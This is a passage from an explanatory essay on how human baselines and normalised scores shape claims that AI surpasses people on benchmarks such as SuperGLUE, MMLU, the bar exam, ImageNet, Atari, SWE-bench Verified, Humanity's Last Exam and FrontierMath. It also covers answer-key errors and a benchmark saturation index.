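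| SuperGLUE (newly measured tasks) | Vote of five crowd workers | 100 for most tasks | $23.75 an hour, up to 30 practice examples | 89.8 across all eight tasks |
| MMLU | Crowd workers | Not given with the score | Not given with the score | 34.5% |
| MMLU | Nobody tested; estimate for the 95th percentile | – | Exam statistics and guesses | 89.8% |
| GPQA | Specialists | 448 | Questions in their own field | 65% |
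| GPQA | Skilled people from other fields | 448 | Web access, over 30 minutes a question | 34% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | More than 400 members of the public | Each person saw some of the puzzles | Two attempts per puzzle | About 60% on average, 100% for the panel |
| OSWorld | Students new to the software | 369 | Median of 112 seconds a task | 72.4% |

### Four meanings of "human level"

These baselines measure four different kinds of human performance. MMLU's 34.5 percent is close to the score of an average person, or at least an average crowd worker. GPQA's 65 percent is an average expert's score, while the MMMU line on the AI Index's chart is the best individual expert's. The GLUE votes and the ARC-AGI-2 panel both pool several people's answers. A vote counts only the most common answer, but the panel gets credit for any puzzle that two of its members solved.

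On MMLU, the date when AI overtook humans shifts by years depending on which humans are the baseline. In the September 2020 paper that introduced the benchmark, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent and UnifiedQA scored 48.9 percent. Both scored higher than the crowd workers, so a chart with crowd workers as the baseline would show AI ahead of humans from the first data point.

The date when AI passed humans on MMLU depends on which humans are used for comparison. Nobody measured average experts across all of its subjects, but if they would score 80 percent, GPT-4 passed them in March 2023 with 86.4 percent. Gemini Ultra passed the 95th-percentile estimate in December 2023, but only with the 32-attempt procedure. A pooled team of specialists might do even better, which would move the crossing date past 2023, although errors in the answer key would limit the team's score.

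The average expert is the relevant baseline for a claim that a model could replace a typical specialist. The best individual is more relevant to a claim that AI exceeds all human ability, though the best person in a small sample is unlikely to be the best in the world. Crowd workers are a reasonable baseline for everyday reading but a poor one for medicine or law.

### Unfair comparisons in language tests

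*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that AI had surpassed people at understanding language. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks (including two diagnostic sets in the ten) and on both versions of SQuAD. The paper argues that these comparisons were unfair to people in several ways.

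On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only part of the test set that systems answered, from 40 percent down to 3 percent. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions and systems answered 3,245. A random sample doesn't favour either side, but a small one makes the human score less precise. People scored 89 percent on BoolQ, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 81 to 94. The best system in the paper's comparison scored 92.4, so its lead could be due to chance.

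People and systems also worked under different conditions. For many tasks, systems trained on thousands of labelled examples, while people had a few dozen at most. Descriptions of the human tests often omit the instructions or who the participants were. In a task called WiC, people decided whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The official answers came from dictionaries, but people had to answer without seeing the definitions.

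Low pay is another possible cause of poor human scores. Workers earned about $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading task in which people scored 91.7 and the best system 96.4. Declerck and colleagues suggest the pay could be one reason for the gap. This is plausible, but none of the studies varied the pay on the same task. People scored lower on BoolQ, which paid $23.75 an hour, than on ReCoRD, but the tasks are too different for this to show that pay doesn't matter.

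The most serious objection is that the answer keys can be unreliable. In one reading question about what changes an object's motion, the key accepts "Mass of the object" and rejects "The object's mass". In another question, the keyed answer is that a footballer can be substituted twice, although the passage doesn't support this. A system can learn these labelling habits from the training set, while a person who reads carefully is marked wrong. In SQuAD, crowd workers like those taking the test wrote the key, so people lost points whenever they disagreed with their peers.

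Declerck and colleagues put six WiC questions to 25 people at a Danish language technology conference. The majority agreed with the official answer on only three. For the word "picture" in two sentences, 18 people said the meaning was the same, but the official answer is that it is different. Six questions are too few to give an error rate for the whole test, especially if the researchers chose them because they looked doubtful. The results do show that language specialists don't share some of the distinctions in the official answers.

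The paper's recommendations include better training and pay, a balance of easy and hard test questions, occasional new test sets, and human judgement alongside automatic scoring. It concludes that there was "no real evidence" of superhuman performance by the language models of the time. It adds that the evidence doesn't show people were still better either, because the human baselines were too weak and nobody had tested people and systems under the right conditions.

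### What newer models have changed

The systems that beat people in that comparison were trained for particular benchmarks. ChatGPT, tested without examples, scored 58.0 percent on COPA, a test of cause and effect where people scored 100 percent, and 64.6 percent on WiC, where people scored 80 percent. Declerck and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their argument because it was still far below human level.

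The explanation that machines beat the human baseline only by learning labelling quirks from thousands of training examples is much weaker than it was in 2023. General models have passed the human baseline on GPQA Diamond, which has no large training set from which they could learn such quirks, although contamination can still raise scores.

The paper also noted that people scored far higher than AI on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, with 87 percent against 54.2 percent. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points, according to Stanford HAI. It worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The human contestants had trained for years, wanted to win and faced the same problems, so this comparison avoids most of the faults the paper found in SuperGLUE.

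Declerck and colleagues also argued that a system should be able to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman. Current models routinely write out their reasoning, but the concern Declerck and colleagues raised, that an explanation may not reflect how the system reached its answer, still applies.

Better models don't make the old human baselines more reliable. The BoolQ figure comes from only 100 questions, MMLU's expert figure includes guesses, and some WiC labels are ambiguous. A model that scores 99 percent on one of these tests matches nearly all the official answers, including some that careful readers would dispute.

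### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Professional exams seem to avoid these problems because thousands of motivated people take them under controlled conditions. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score of about 298 out of 400, around the top 10 percent of test-takers.

Eric Martínez found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) that GPT-4's reported 90th percentile appeared to be based on results of the February exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score lower on average than July candidates. Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile among other groups of test-takers.

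| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | About 90 | – |
| July test-takers | Below 69 | About 48 |
| First-time test-takers | About 62 | About 42 |
| People who passed | About 48 | About 15 |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 was about average overall and weak on the essays compared with people who went on to become lawyers. The last two rows depend on statistical assumptions because the full distribution of scores wasn't available. The essay results are also less reliable because official bar examiners did not grade GPT-4's essays.

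The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam is more robust than its percentile, because a pass depends on a fixed score and not on who else took the exam. GPT-4's reported score was well above the pass mark. A percentile among first-time candidates compares it with law graduates, and a percentile among successful candidates compares it with new lawyers. No percentile shows how GPT-4 would compare with lawyers who have practised for ten years, because they don't normally retake the exam.

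MMLU's expert baseline has the same weakness. The 95th percentile of medical candidates is a high standard because nearly all of them have been to medical school, but on an exam open to everyone it could be much lower.

### Does an exam measure the same thing in a model?

Even with the right comparison group, an exam may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) explains this through *external validity*, the extent to which a test's conclusions hold outside the setting where it was developed. An intelligence test that works well for people would give a dog zero because dogs can't read the questions, even though they clearly have some intelligence.

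With language models, the error can go the other way. A bar exam tests only a small part of what a lawyer does. It can leave out the rest because people who know the law well have usually learned other skills too, such as how to follow a long conversation or notice that a document is missing. Models learn differently, so a model with the same score may lack those untested skills. For example, almost any human medallist at the Mathematical Olympiad could read an analog clock, so nobody would think of testing it. Stanford HAI reports that in the year a model won gold there, the best model on a test called ClockBench read analog clocks correctly 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people.

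The best reply is that an exam can be useful without measuring the same trait in a model as it does in a person. Burden argues that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. Universities use entrance exams because they help predict how students will do later. If models with higher exam scores also do better legal research, the exam is informative about models, whatever happens inside them.

This reply is convincing for comparisons between models, provided that someone checks the prediction against real work, but it doesn't justify comparing models with the human line. Suppose that people who score 298 on the bar exam can handle 90 percent of a junior lawyer's tasks, while models with that score can handle 60 percent. The score could still rank people correctly against other people and models against other models, but a model would be less useful than a person with the same score. To place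 them on the same scale, researchers would have to test both on the work itself.

### How to report a human baseline

Many benchmark reports give too little information for readers to judge the human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. One stated a time limit for its annotators, and one gave the screen resolution.

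Time limits can greatly affect human scores. On LongBench v2, which has questions about very long documents, human experts had 15 minutes per question and scored 53.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI. The best model in the comparison scored 57.7 percent. The experts may have run out of time to read, but a chart with only the two scores would leave out the time limit.

Declerck and colleagues recommended publishing each participant's answers separately, along with their background, pay, training and instructions. A reader could then calculate the average, the best individual score and the majority vote from the same data, and choose the baseline that fits the claim. Kevin Wei and colleagues followed in 2025 with a checklist for human baselines and applied it to 115 existing ones.

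A second proposal from 2025 is aimed at AI companies. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report that uses a human baseline should describe:

- who the participants were and how the testers recruited them
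- the human results, and any differences between the human test and the AI test
- how the testers got people to perform at their best, for example through instructions, time and incentives

A report without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and give another point of comparison. The standard covers only how clearly a company reports a test, so a company could meet it with a poor baseline that it describes clearly. McCaslin and colleagues also let companies withhold dangerous details if an independent body sees those details and publishes a statement.

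*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that three developers' model reports from spring 2025, shortly before the standard came out, only partly met it. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. Many of the gaps would be easy to fix, since one company often already published what another left out.

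## Putting unlike scores on one human-relative axis

Scores for labelling photographs, answering exam questions and playing video games need a common scale before one chart can show them together. The usual method is to rescale each raw score against the human baseline, which gives a *normalised score*. Three formulas are common. On any single benchmark, all three give the same date for AI reaching the human baseline, but they give different values for how far AI is from that baseline and how fast one benchmark's curve rises compared with another's.

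### What each formula leaves out

Kiela and colleagues' chart measures every result against the gap at the start:

(score − human) / |start − human|

Contextual AI starts each curve at the best result in the benchmark's own paper and sets that result to −1, so the chart doesn't show how large the original gap was. On MMLU, the best model in the first paper was 40.9 points below the human estimate. On ImageNet, the 2012 winner was 11.3 points below the human annotator. If both curves start from those results, one more point of accuracy moves the ImageNet curve 3.6 times as far as the MMLU curve. The starting point also depends on which systems the benchmark's creators happened to test. If they missed a better one, the curve jumps when someone tries it, even though AI hasn't improved.

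The AI Index divides one score by the other:

score / human

Dividing a model's score by the human score needs no starting result and is easier to read. Stanford HAI explains that a value of 105 percent means a model performs 5 percent better than the human baseline. But that 5 percent can be a large or small lead, depending on the test. On ImageNet, 105 percent would be an accuracy of 99.6 percent, with about one-fourteenth of the human annotator's errors. On OSWorld, where people complete 72.35 percent of the tasks, it would be 76.0 percent, with 13 percent fewer failures than people. A perfect score is 105.4 percent on ImageNet and 138 percent on OSWorld, so a curve that flattens just above the human line may have reached the test's maximum score.

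Researchers who train programs to play Atari video games subtract a second reference point:

(score − random) / (human − random)

"Random" is the score of a program that chooses its moves at random. Zero now means no skill, which makes the bottom of the scale easier to interpret. The weakness is that the denominator is small when the human score is only slightly above random play, so a modest gain becomes a very large percentage.

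### ImageNet on five scales

The annotator's top-5 error was 5.1 percent, which is an accuracy of 94.9 percent. The 2017 winner's accuracy was 97.75 percent, 2.85 points higher. On Kiela and colleagues' curve, the 2017 winner scores 2.85/11.32, or +0.25, if the curve starts with the 2012 winner (83.58 percent), and 2.85/23.1, or +0.12, if it starts with the 2010 winner (71.8 percent). On the AI Index scale, it scores 97.75/94.9, or 103 percent.

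A literal reading of Contextual AI's rule gives a much larger number. The paper that describes the contest and reports the human score came out in 2014, after five contests, and its best result is Google's 93.34 percent. Starting the curve there leaves a gap of only 1.56 points to the human score, which would put the 2017 winner at +1.83. Changing only the curve's first point can therefore change the winner's height above the human line by a factor of 15.

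Two other scales are based on mistakes. The *error ratio* divides the system's error rate by the human error rate, so 1 is the human level and lower is better. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one, which was about 19 for the annotator and about 43 for the 2017 winner. The last column of the table subtracts the annotator's log-odds from the winner's.

| Year | Accuracy | Start in 2012 | Start in 2010 | AI Index scale | Error ratio | Log-odds above human |
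|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 83.58% | −1.00 | −0.49 | 88% | 3.22 | −1.30 |
| 2013 | 88.26% | −0.59 | −0.29 | 93% | 2.30 | −0.91 |
| 2014 | 93.34% | −0.14 | −0.07 | 98% | 1.31 | −0.28 |
| 2015 | 96.43% | +0.14 | +0.07 | 102% | 0.70 | +0.37 |
| 2016 | 97.01% | +0.19 | +0.09 | 102% | 0.59 | +0.56 |
| 2017 | 97.75% | +0.25 | +0.12 | 103% | 0.44 | +0.85 |

The crossing necessarily falls in 2015 in every column, because each formula treats the system's score and the human score alike and keeps them in the same order. A system that beats the annotator on raw accuracy also does so on all five scales. Changing the annotator or the scoring rule can still move the date by years.

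Converting scores to a human-relative axis doesn't preserve distances in the same way. At "103 percent", the 2017 winner looks barely better than the person, yet it made less than half as many errors. Both descriptions are correct. Switching from the person to the machine raises the share of photographs with a usable label only from 94.9 to 97.75 percent, but it more than halves the work for someone who has to find and fix the wrong labels.

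The choice of scale also changes the slope of the curve. In the four columns between accuracy and log-odds, the progress from 2016 to 2017 is only about a sixth of the progress from 2012 to 2013. All four are linear conversions of accuracy, so they can stretch or flip the curve but not bend it. The log-odds conversion is nonlinear, and on that scale the last year's progress was three-quarters as large as the first year's. The four linear columns therefore suggest that image recognition had nearly stopped improving, while log-odds suggest that it had slowed a little.

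Log-odds suit long trends better because they don't force a curve to flatten near 100 percent. But they also magnify flaws in the last few questions. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent counts for about as much as going from 90 to 99, so a handful of wrong labels can affect the result as much as years of research. If people score 100 percent, as they did on the cause-and-effect test COPA, their log-odds are infinite and can't be used for comparison.

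The human score is also uncertain. The approximate range for the annotator's error was 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Across that range, the 2017 winner's score on the AI Index scale varies only from 102 to 104 percent. On Kiela and colleagues' scale, with a 2012 start, it varies from +0.15 to +0.40, because the human score appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

### Marks for guessing

Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, where the estimated expert score is 89.8 percent. Under the AI Index formula, guessing therefore counts as 28 percent of human performance. The Atari formula subtracts the score for guessing, so guessing counts as zero.

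| Who answered | Raw MMLU score | Share of the human score | With guessing subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 25.0% | 28% | 0% |
| Crowd workers | 34.5% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemini Ultra, 32 attempts | 90.0% | 100.2% | 100.3% |

The correction changes the scores of weak systems most and hardly affects those near human performance. It lowers GPT-3 from about half of human performance to less than a third. This widens the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 from 47 points to 66, so progress on MMLU looks slower on a chart without the correction.

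The correction for guessing has a larger effect on tests with two options, such as WiC. ChatGPT scored 64.6 percent on WiC, which is 81 percent of the human score of 80. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and subtracting that from both scores lowers ChatGPT's share of the human score to 49 percent.

Correcting for random guessing barely changes ImageNet scores, because random guesses earn only 0.5 percent. OSWorld has no answer options, but 30 of its 369 tasks are impossible, so a program that declared every task impossible would score 8 percent and appear at 11 percent of human performance. Low scores on the AI Index chart therefore mean different things for different benchmarks, even though the curves share an axis that starts at zero.

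### SWE-bench Verified at "close to 100%"

Readers can easily mistake a normalised score for a raw one. The AI Index's technical chapter, for example, gives two seemingly contradictory figures for SWE-bench Verified, "close to 100%" and 76.8 percent. The full report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), resolves the contradiction in its list of main findings, where it reports a rise from 60 percent to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline". The chapter makes the same claim without mentioning the human baseline.

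The press mostly repeated the shorter version. The AI news site The Decoder, like OODA Loop, reported a jump to nearly 100 percent without mentioning a baseline. *The Stanford AI Index 2026 and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), an article for software teams, also dropped the "nearly" and put "SWE-bench at 100%" in its title. The programmer Simon Willison described the leaderboard with the 76.8 percent score, which covers 500 tasks. Its best model fixed 384 faults and left 116, so a team that planned around the headline would have expected too much.

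The Index doesn't name the human baseline it used, but it says that models were close to the baseline and still below it. If "close" means at least 95 percent of the baseline, the human score must have been between about 77 and 81 percent. The table compares this range with the human scores that could plausibly serve as the baseline.

| Possible human baseline | Human score | 76.8% as a share of it |
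|---|---|---|
| Original human repairs, judged by the automated grader | 100% | 77% |
| Flawless programmer who fails only on faulty tasks | 90–95% | 81–85% |
| Original human repairs, judged by software maintainers | 68% | 113% |
| Baseline that would fit the Index's description | 77–81% | 95–100% |

The first row is 100 percent by construction, because the benchmark's creators took the tasks from faults that people had already repaired. The second uses an estimate from *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks have errors. Epoch AI also describes how 93 software developers vetted the benchmark, three per task, but they judged whether the tasks were fair, not how many a developer could solve. The third row comes from METR and mixes two scoring rules, since an automated grader scored the model's repairs and maintainers judged the human ones.

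None of the three fits, and the 2024 figure doesn't help much either. METR writes that the best models of early 2025 could complete 40 to 52 percent of the tasks. If that was about 60 percent of the baseline, the human score was between 67 and 87 percent. A baseline near 80 is consistent with everything the Index reports, but we still don't know where it came from or whether any person ever took the test. Until Stanford HAI identifies the baseline, there is little support for the claim that AI had almost caught up with human programmers on this benchmark.

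The missing baseline also makes later results confusing. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a raw score of 95.0 percent, according to Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026). Against a baseline of 80 percent, that would be 119 percent of human performance. A reader who remembered "near 100%" from the Index in April would think the best models had become slightly worse.

Changing the human baseline does not correct flaws in the test. If models have seen some of the answers in training, dividing their scores by a human score does not remove that advantage. OpenAI called SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated and recommended a replacement in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published two months before the Index.

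### Dividing by a measured human score

METR measured the human reference in a study with software maintainers. Without knowing which were which, the maintainers reviewed repairs by five AI models and 47 human-written repairs that the projects had originally accepted. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate for the human repairs. A raw rate of 34 percent therefore becomes an adjusted score of 50.

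The adjustment is reasonable, because a model shouldn't lose points for strictness that people face too. But the human repairs all pass the automated grader, so the adjustment raises only the maintainers' acceptance rates. This cuts the average gap between those rates and the grader's scores by almost a third.

| | Raw rates | As a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between grader and maintainers | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
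| Difference in yearly improvement | 15.5 points | 9.6 points |
| Standard error of that difference | 4.6 points | 5.5 points |

In the second row, which compares trends, the automated grader shows faster progress than the maintainers do on both scales. With raw rates, the difference is more than three times its standard error, which would normally be strong evidence. After the division, it is less than twice its standard error, and METR calls it only suggestive. When METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the adjusted difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In every version, the grader overstates how many repairs maintainers would accept, but the finding that it also overstates the speed of progress depends on the scale and the choice of models.

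METR's error margins leave out uncertainty in the human rate. With 47 repairs, an observed rate of 68 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 54 to 80 percent. The model with a raw rate of 34 percent would then have an adjusted score between 43 and 63. Any error in the human rate affects every point on the curve, so testing the models more can't reduce it.

METR also warns against treating the adjusted scores as a fair comparison between people and models. The models had one attempt, while the human repairs had already been through review, where developers usually revise their work in response to comments.

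### Averages can cross at different dates

Rescaling a single benchmark doesn't change the date when models pass human performance, but for an average of several benchmarks, the choice of scale can change that date. Suppose that people score 95 percent on one test and 50 percent on another, and a model scores 90 and 54. On the AI Index scale, the model gets 95 and 108 percent, for an average of 101, just above the human line. Its error rates are 2.0 and 0.92 times the human rates, for an average of 1.46, which is clearly worse than human. Its average log-odds are also below the human average.

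### Atari and the average of 57 games

Atari research has had to deal with this problem for years because its headline results are averages across games. The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, that researchers use to test programs that learn by trial and error. The standard set has 57 games, and their points can't simply be added up because the scoring ranges differ so much. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while those in Chopper Command can reach 999,900 (Fan, 2021, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*). The random-to-human formula was meant to make such games comparable.

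The human scores for most of the games come from DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN, the first program to reach human level in many of them. One professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each with the sound off. The human score is the mean of these rounds. Like the ImageNet annotator's figure, it is a careful measurement of one person with limited practice. Later papers often call it the "human average", which can be misread as an average over many people.

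A few games can still dominate the mean of normalised scores. Suppose the tester scores 15 in Pong and 10,000 in Chopper Command, while random play scores −21 and 1,000. A perfect program gets 42/36, or 117 percent, in Pong and 998,900/9,000, or about 11,100 percent, in Chopper Command. A program that played Chopper Command perfectly and the other 56 games at random would have a mean of 195 percent, nearly twice the human level.

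Researchers have tried several ways around this:

| Summary | The one-game program's result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 195% | A few games with huge scores can decide it |
| Median | 0% | Ignores how good or bad the program is away from the middle |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 1.8% | Gives no credit for being better than the tester |

These weaknesses affect real rankings. Fan reports that a program called Go-Explore had the highest mean of its time but failed at games such as Breakout and Boxing. Agent57, a DeepMind program, beat the human score in all 57 games and so led on the capped scale, but MuZero, another DeepMind program, had a higher mean and median. Developers can also raise the median by tuning a program on the few games near the middle of its results. Fan recommends reporting both the mean and the median. A table of all 57 results is safer still, because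 it shows how many games a program plays well.

Fan's larger complaint is about the tester. Two hours of practice is little for a game that enthusiasts have played for decades, so beating the tester in every game is weak grounds for calling a program superhuman. Fan therefore replaces the tester's scores with human world records:

(score − random) / (world record − random)

On this scale Agent57 has a mean of 125.92 percent, and GDI-H³, a program Fan helped to develop, has a mean of 154.27 percent. Fan nevertheless concludes that such programs are still far from superhuman performance. A mean above 100 percent shows only that a program broke at least one record. A program could reach 126 percent by tripling the record in 24 games and playing the other 33 at random. To limit this effect, Toromanoff and colleagues had earlier proposed capping each game's score at twice the world record.

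Changing the baseline can also reverse the order of two programs, even though their raw scores stay the same. MuZero has a much higher median than GDI-H³ when the tester is the reference, but a lower one when the records are. A record can be close to the tester's score in one game and hundreds of times higher in another, so a different game becomes the median. The order couldn't reverse on a single game, because both programs would be compared with the same human score.

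World records aren't a neutral standard either. In many games, points build up for as long as the player survives, and a record attempt can last far longer than the tester's five minutes. Different people also set the records, each specializing in a particular game, so together the records don't represent any one player's ability. They are useful for judging whether a program exceeds what people have achieved, while the tester's scores suit the more modest question of whether it plays competently.

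Neither baseline accounts for the amount of practice. DeepMind's tester had about two hours of practice per game, while Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames of video, which Fan calculates is equal to 52.7 years of continuous play.

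## Which benchmarks enter the chart, and when

Models now pass the human score on a new benchmark much sooner than they used to. Programs took well over a decade to match people at reading MNIST, a set of handwritten digits published in 1998, and at transcribing Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls from the early 1990s. They took about a year on GLUE, and Contextual AI reports that they took even less time on SuperGLUE, which was meant to be a longer-lasting replacement. Part of this trend comes from how researchers build tests and which ones people plot. But progress has also sped up, and most forecasters have underestimated it.

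### Why newer tests take less time to beat

Some benchmarks enter the chart when models are already close to the human score. When Nangia and Bowman published their human score for GLUE in 2019, the best model was 3.2 points behind, so even slow progress would have closed the gap quickly.

A higher first score shortens the time models take to reach the human baseline but does not reduce their gain per year, so the table divides the gap between the first score and the baseline by the time models took to close it. GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the first on that benchmark, is from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives the same rate in log-odds.

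| Benchmark | First result | Human baseline | Time to pass it | Points a year | Log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 | 71.8% (2010) | 94.9% | 5 years | 5 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 48.9% (2020) | 89.8% | 3¼ years | 13 | 0.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (2023) | 81.2% | 13 months | 39 | 1.8 |

The GPQA gap was nearly twice as wide as ImageNet's, and models closed it in about a fifth of the time, so a head start can't explain the GPQA result. If the baseline is the 70 percent that OpenAI's specialists scored, models still closed the gap at 37 points a year. However, three benchmarks can't establish a general trend, and points on different tests aren't equivalent.

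The first score also depends on which system took the test. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2 percent. OpenAI announced its model o3 the next month, and the figure rose to 24 percent. A curve that starts in December leaves out that rise.

Even a single model can have several scores that could serve as a benchmark's starting point on the chart. A commenter from Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, wrote under the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two scores, one of 10 percent or less and one of 25 percent or more. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11 percent, and the commenter didn't know what conditions had produced OpenAI's higher scores.

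Finally, some tests include only questions that current models fail. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions, of which a model always solves 500, solves 200 half the time and never solves 300. The model tries each question once, and the 400 it misses become the test. A later model reliably solves the 500, the 200 and 100 of the remaining 300.

| Questions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
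| All 1,000 candidates | 60% | 80% |
| The 400 that the old model missed | 12.5% | 50% |

The same improvement is 20 points on the full set of candidate questions and 37.5 points on the filtered set. Filtering lowers the first score on the chart and makes the curve steeper, but it doesn't explain why models beat new tests sooner. It should make a test last longer, because a score of 90 percent allows only 40 misses on the filtered set, compared with 100 on the full set.

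### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models had scored above 90 percent on MMLU. The exam has 2,500 expert-written questions from dozens of subjects and is meant to be the last broad academic test with fixed answers (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes how its questions were filtered. A question reached human reviewers only if several leading models failed it or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this filter. The first models on the leaderboard then scored below 10 percent. Phan and colleagues took the low scores as a sign of a significant gap between models and human experts. The gap may well have been real, but the scores are weak evidence of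 it because the filter had removed questions that the models could answer.

The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is now 54.8 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points, and the second-best is 46.5 percent. Models have therefore gained at least 45 points in less than two years. Some answers may have leaked into training data, but much of the gain must be real because the questions have changed little since April 2025.

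The organisers have changed the question set twice:

- In April 2025 they removed errors reported by the public and questions whose answers were easy to find online, and replaced some of them. Scores stayed similar.
- In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a separate edition that it keeps correcting. It also swapped some easy questions for harder ones.

The second change would make a model's score fall even if the model stayed the same, so the two editions need separate curves.

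Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5 percent of submissions have wrong answers and all of them pass the filter, along with 15 percent of the rest. About 19 percent of all submissions then pass, close to the actual share, and 26 percent of those have a wrong answer. Human reviewers have to catch these errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

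That article reports an audit in which FutureHouse, a research organisation, combined an AI search tool with human experts. Ríos (2025) gives the details in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* and also blames the selection rule. The audit covered 321 chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about half, and the rest depended on interpretation.

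About 93 wrong answers would be less than 4 percent of the whole exam, too few to explain why the best model misses 45 percent. But the audit did not cover the other subjects. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, also reports that faulty questions bias the models' measured accuracy.

### FrontierMath and its corrected answers

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. By the end of 2025, the best model solved 40.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Digital Applied (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached roughly 88 percent on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems.

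The problems changed between those two results. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The original set had 350 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the update affected 42 percent of them.

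If each of those errors had caused a correct solution to lose the point, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58 percent on the old version. A model that could solve 80 percent of the problems would have scored about 46 percent, and its score would have jumped by 34 points on the day of the update. The real effect was probably smaller, because not every error changes the result. A chart that joins the two versions would still count the effect of the corrections as progress in the models.

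The errors had also made models look more limited than they were. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 29 percent of the problems in one try and 46 percent in at least one of 32 tries. Each doubling of tries helped less than the one before, so Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50 percent. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

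No number of tries can produce an accepted answer when the answer key is wrong, so an error in the key can look like a limit on GPT-5's ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one such case, a public sample problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but their answer didn't match the official one.

### The saturation index

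Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks to find out how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores don't reliably separate the top models but could still rise, the benchmark has only stagnated.

Their *saturation index* compares the spread of the top five scores with the uncertainty in those scores. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth-best and n the number of questions, then:

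SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the estimated standard error of the gap between first and fifth place, so R is the gap relative to chance variation. If the top five are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0.

On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2 percent and the fifth-best 98.2. Dividing this 1.0-point gap by the standard error of 3.4 points gives an R of about 0.30, so the saturation index, exp(−R²), is 0.92. In the study, an index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

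That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. The usual formula divides by n, the number of questions, but they divide by its square root, which treats 500 questions as if they were about 22. They did this because benchmark sizes range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. The last column of the table shows five of their examples recalculated with the usual formula.

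| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.00 |
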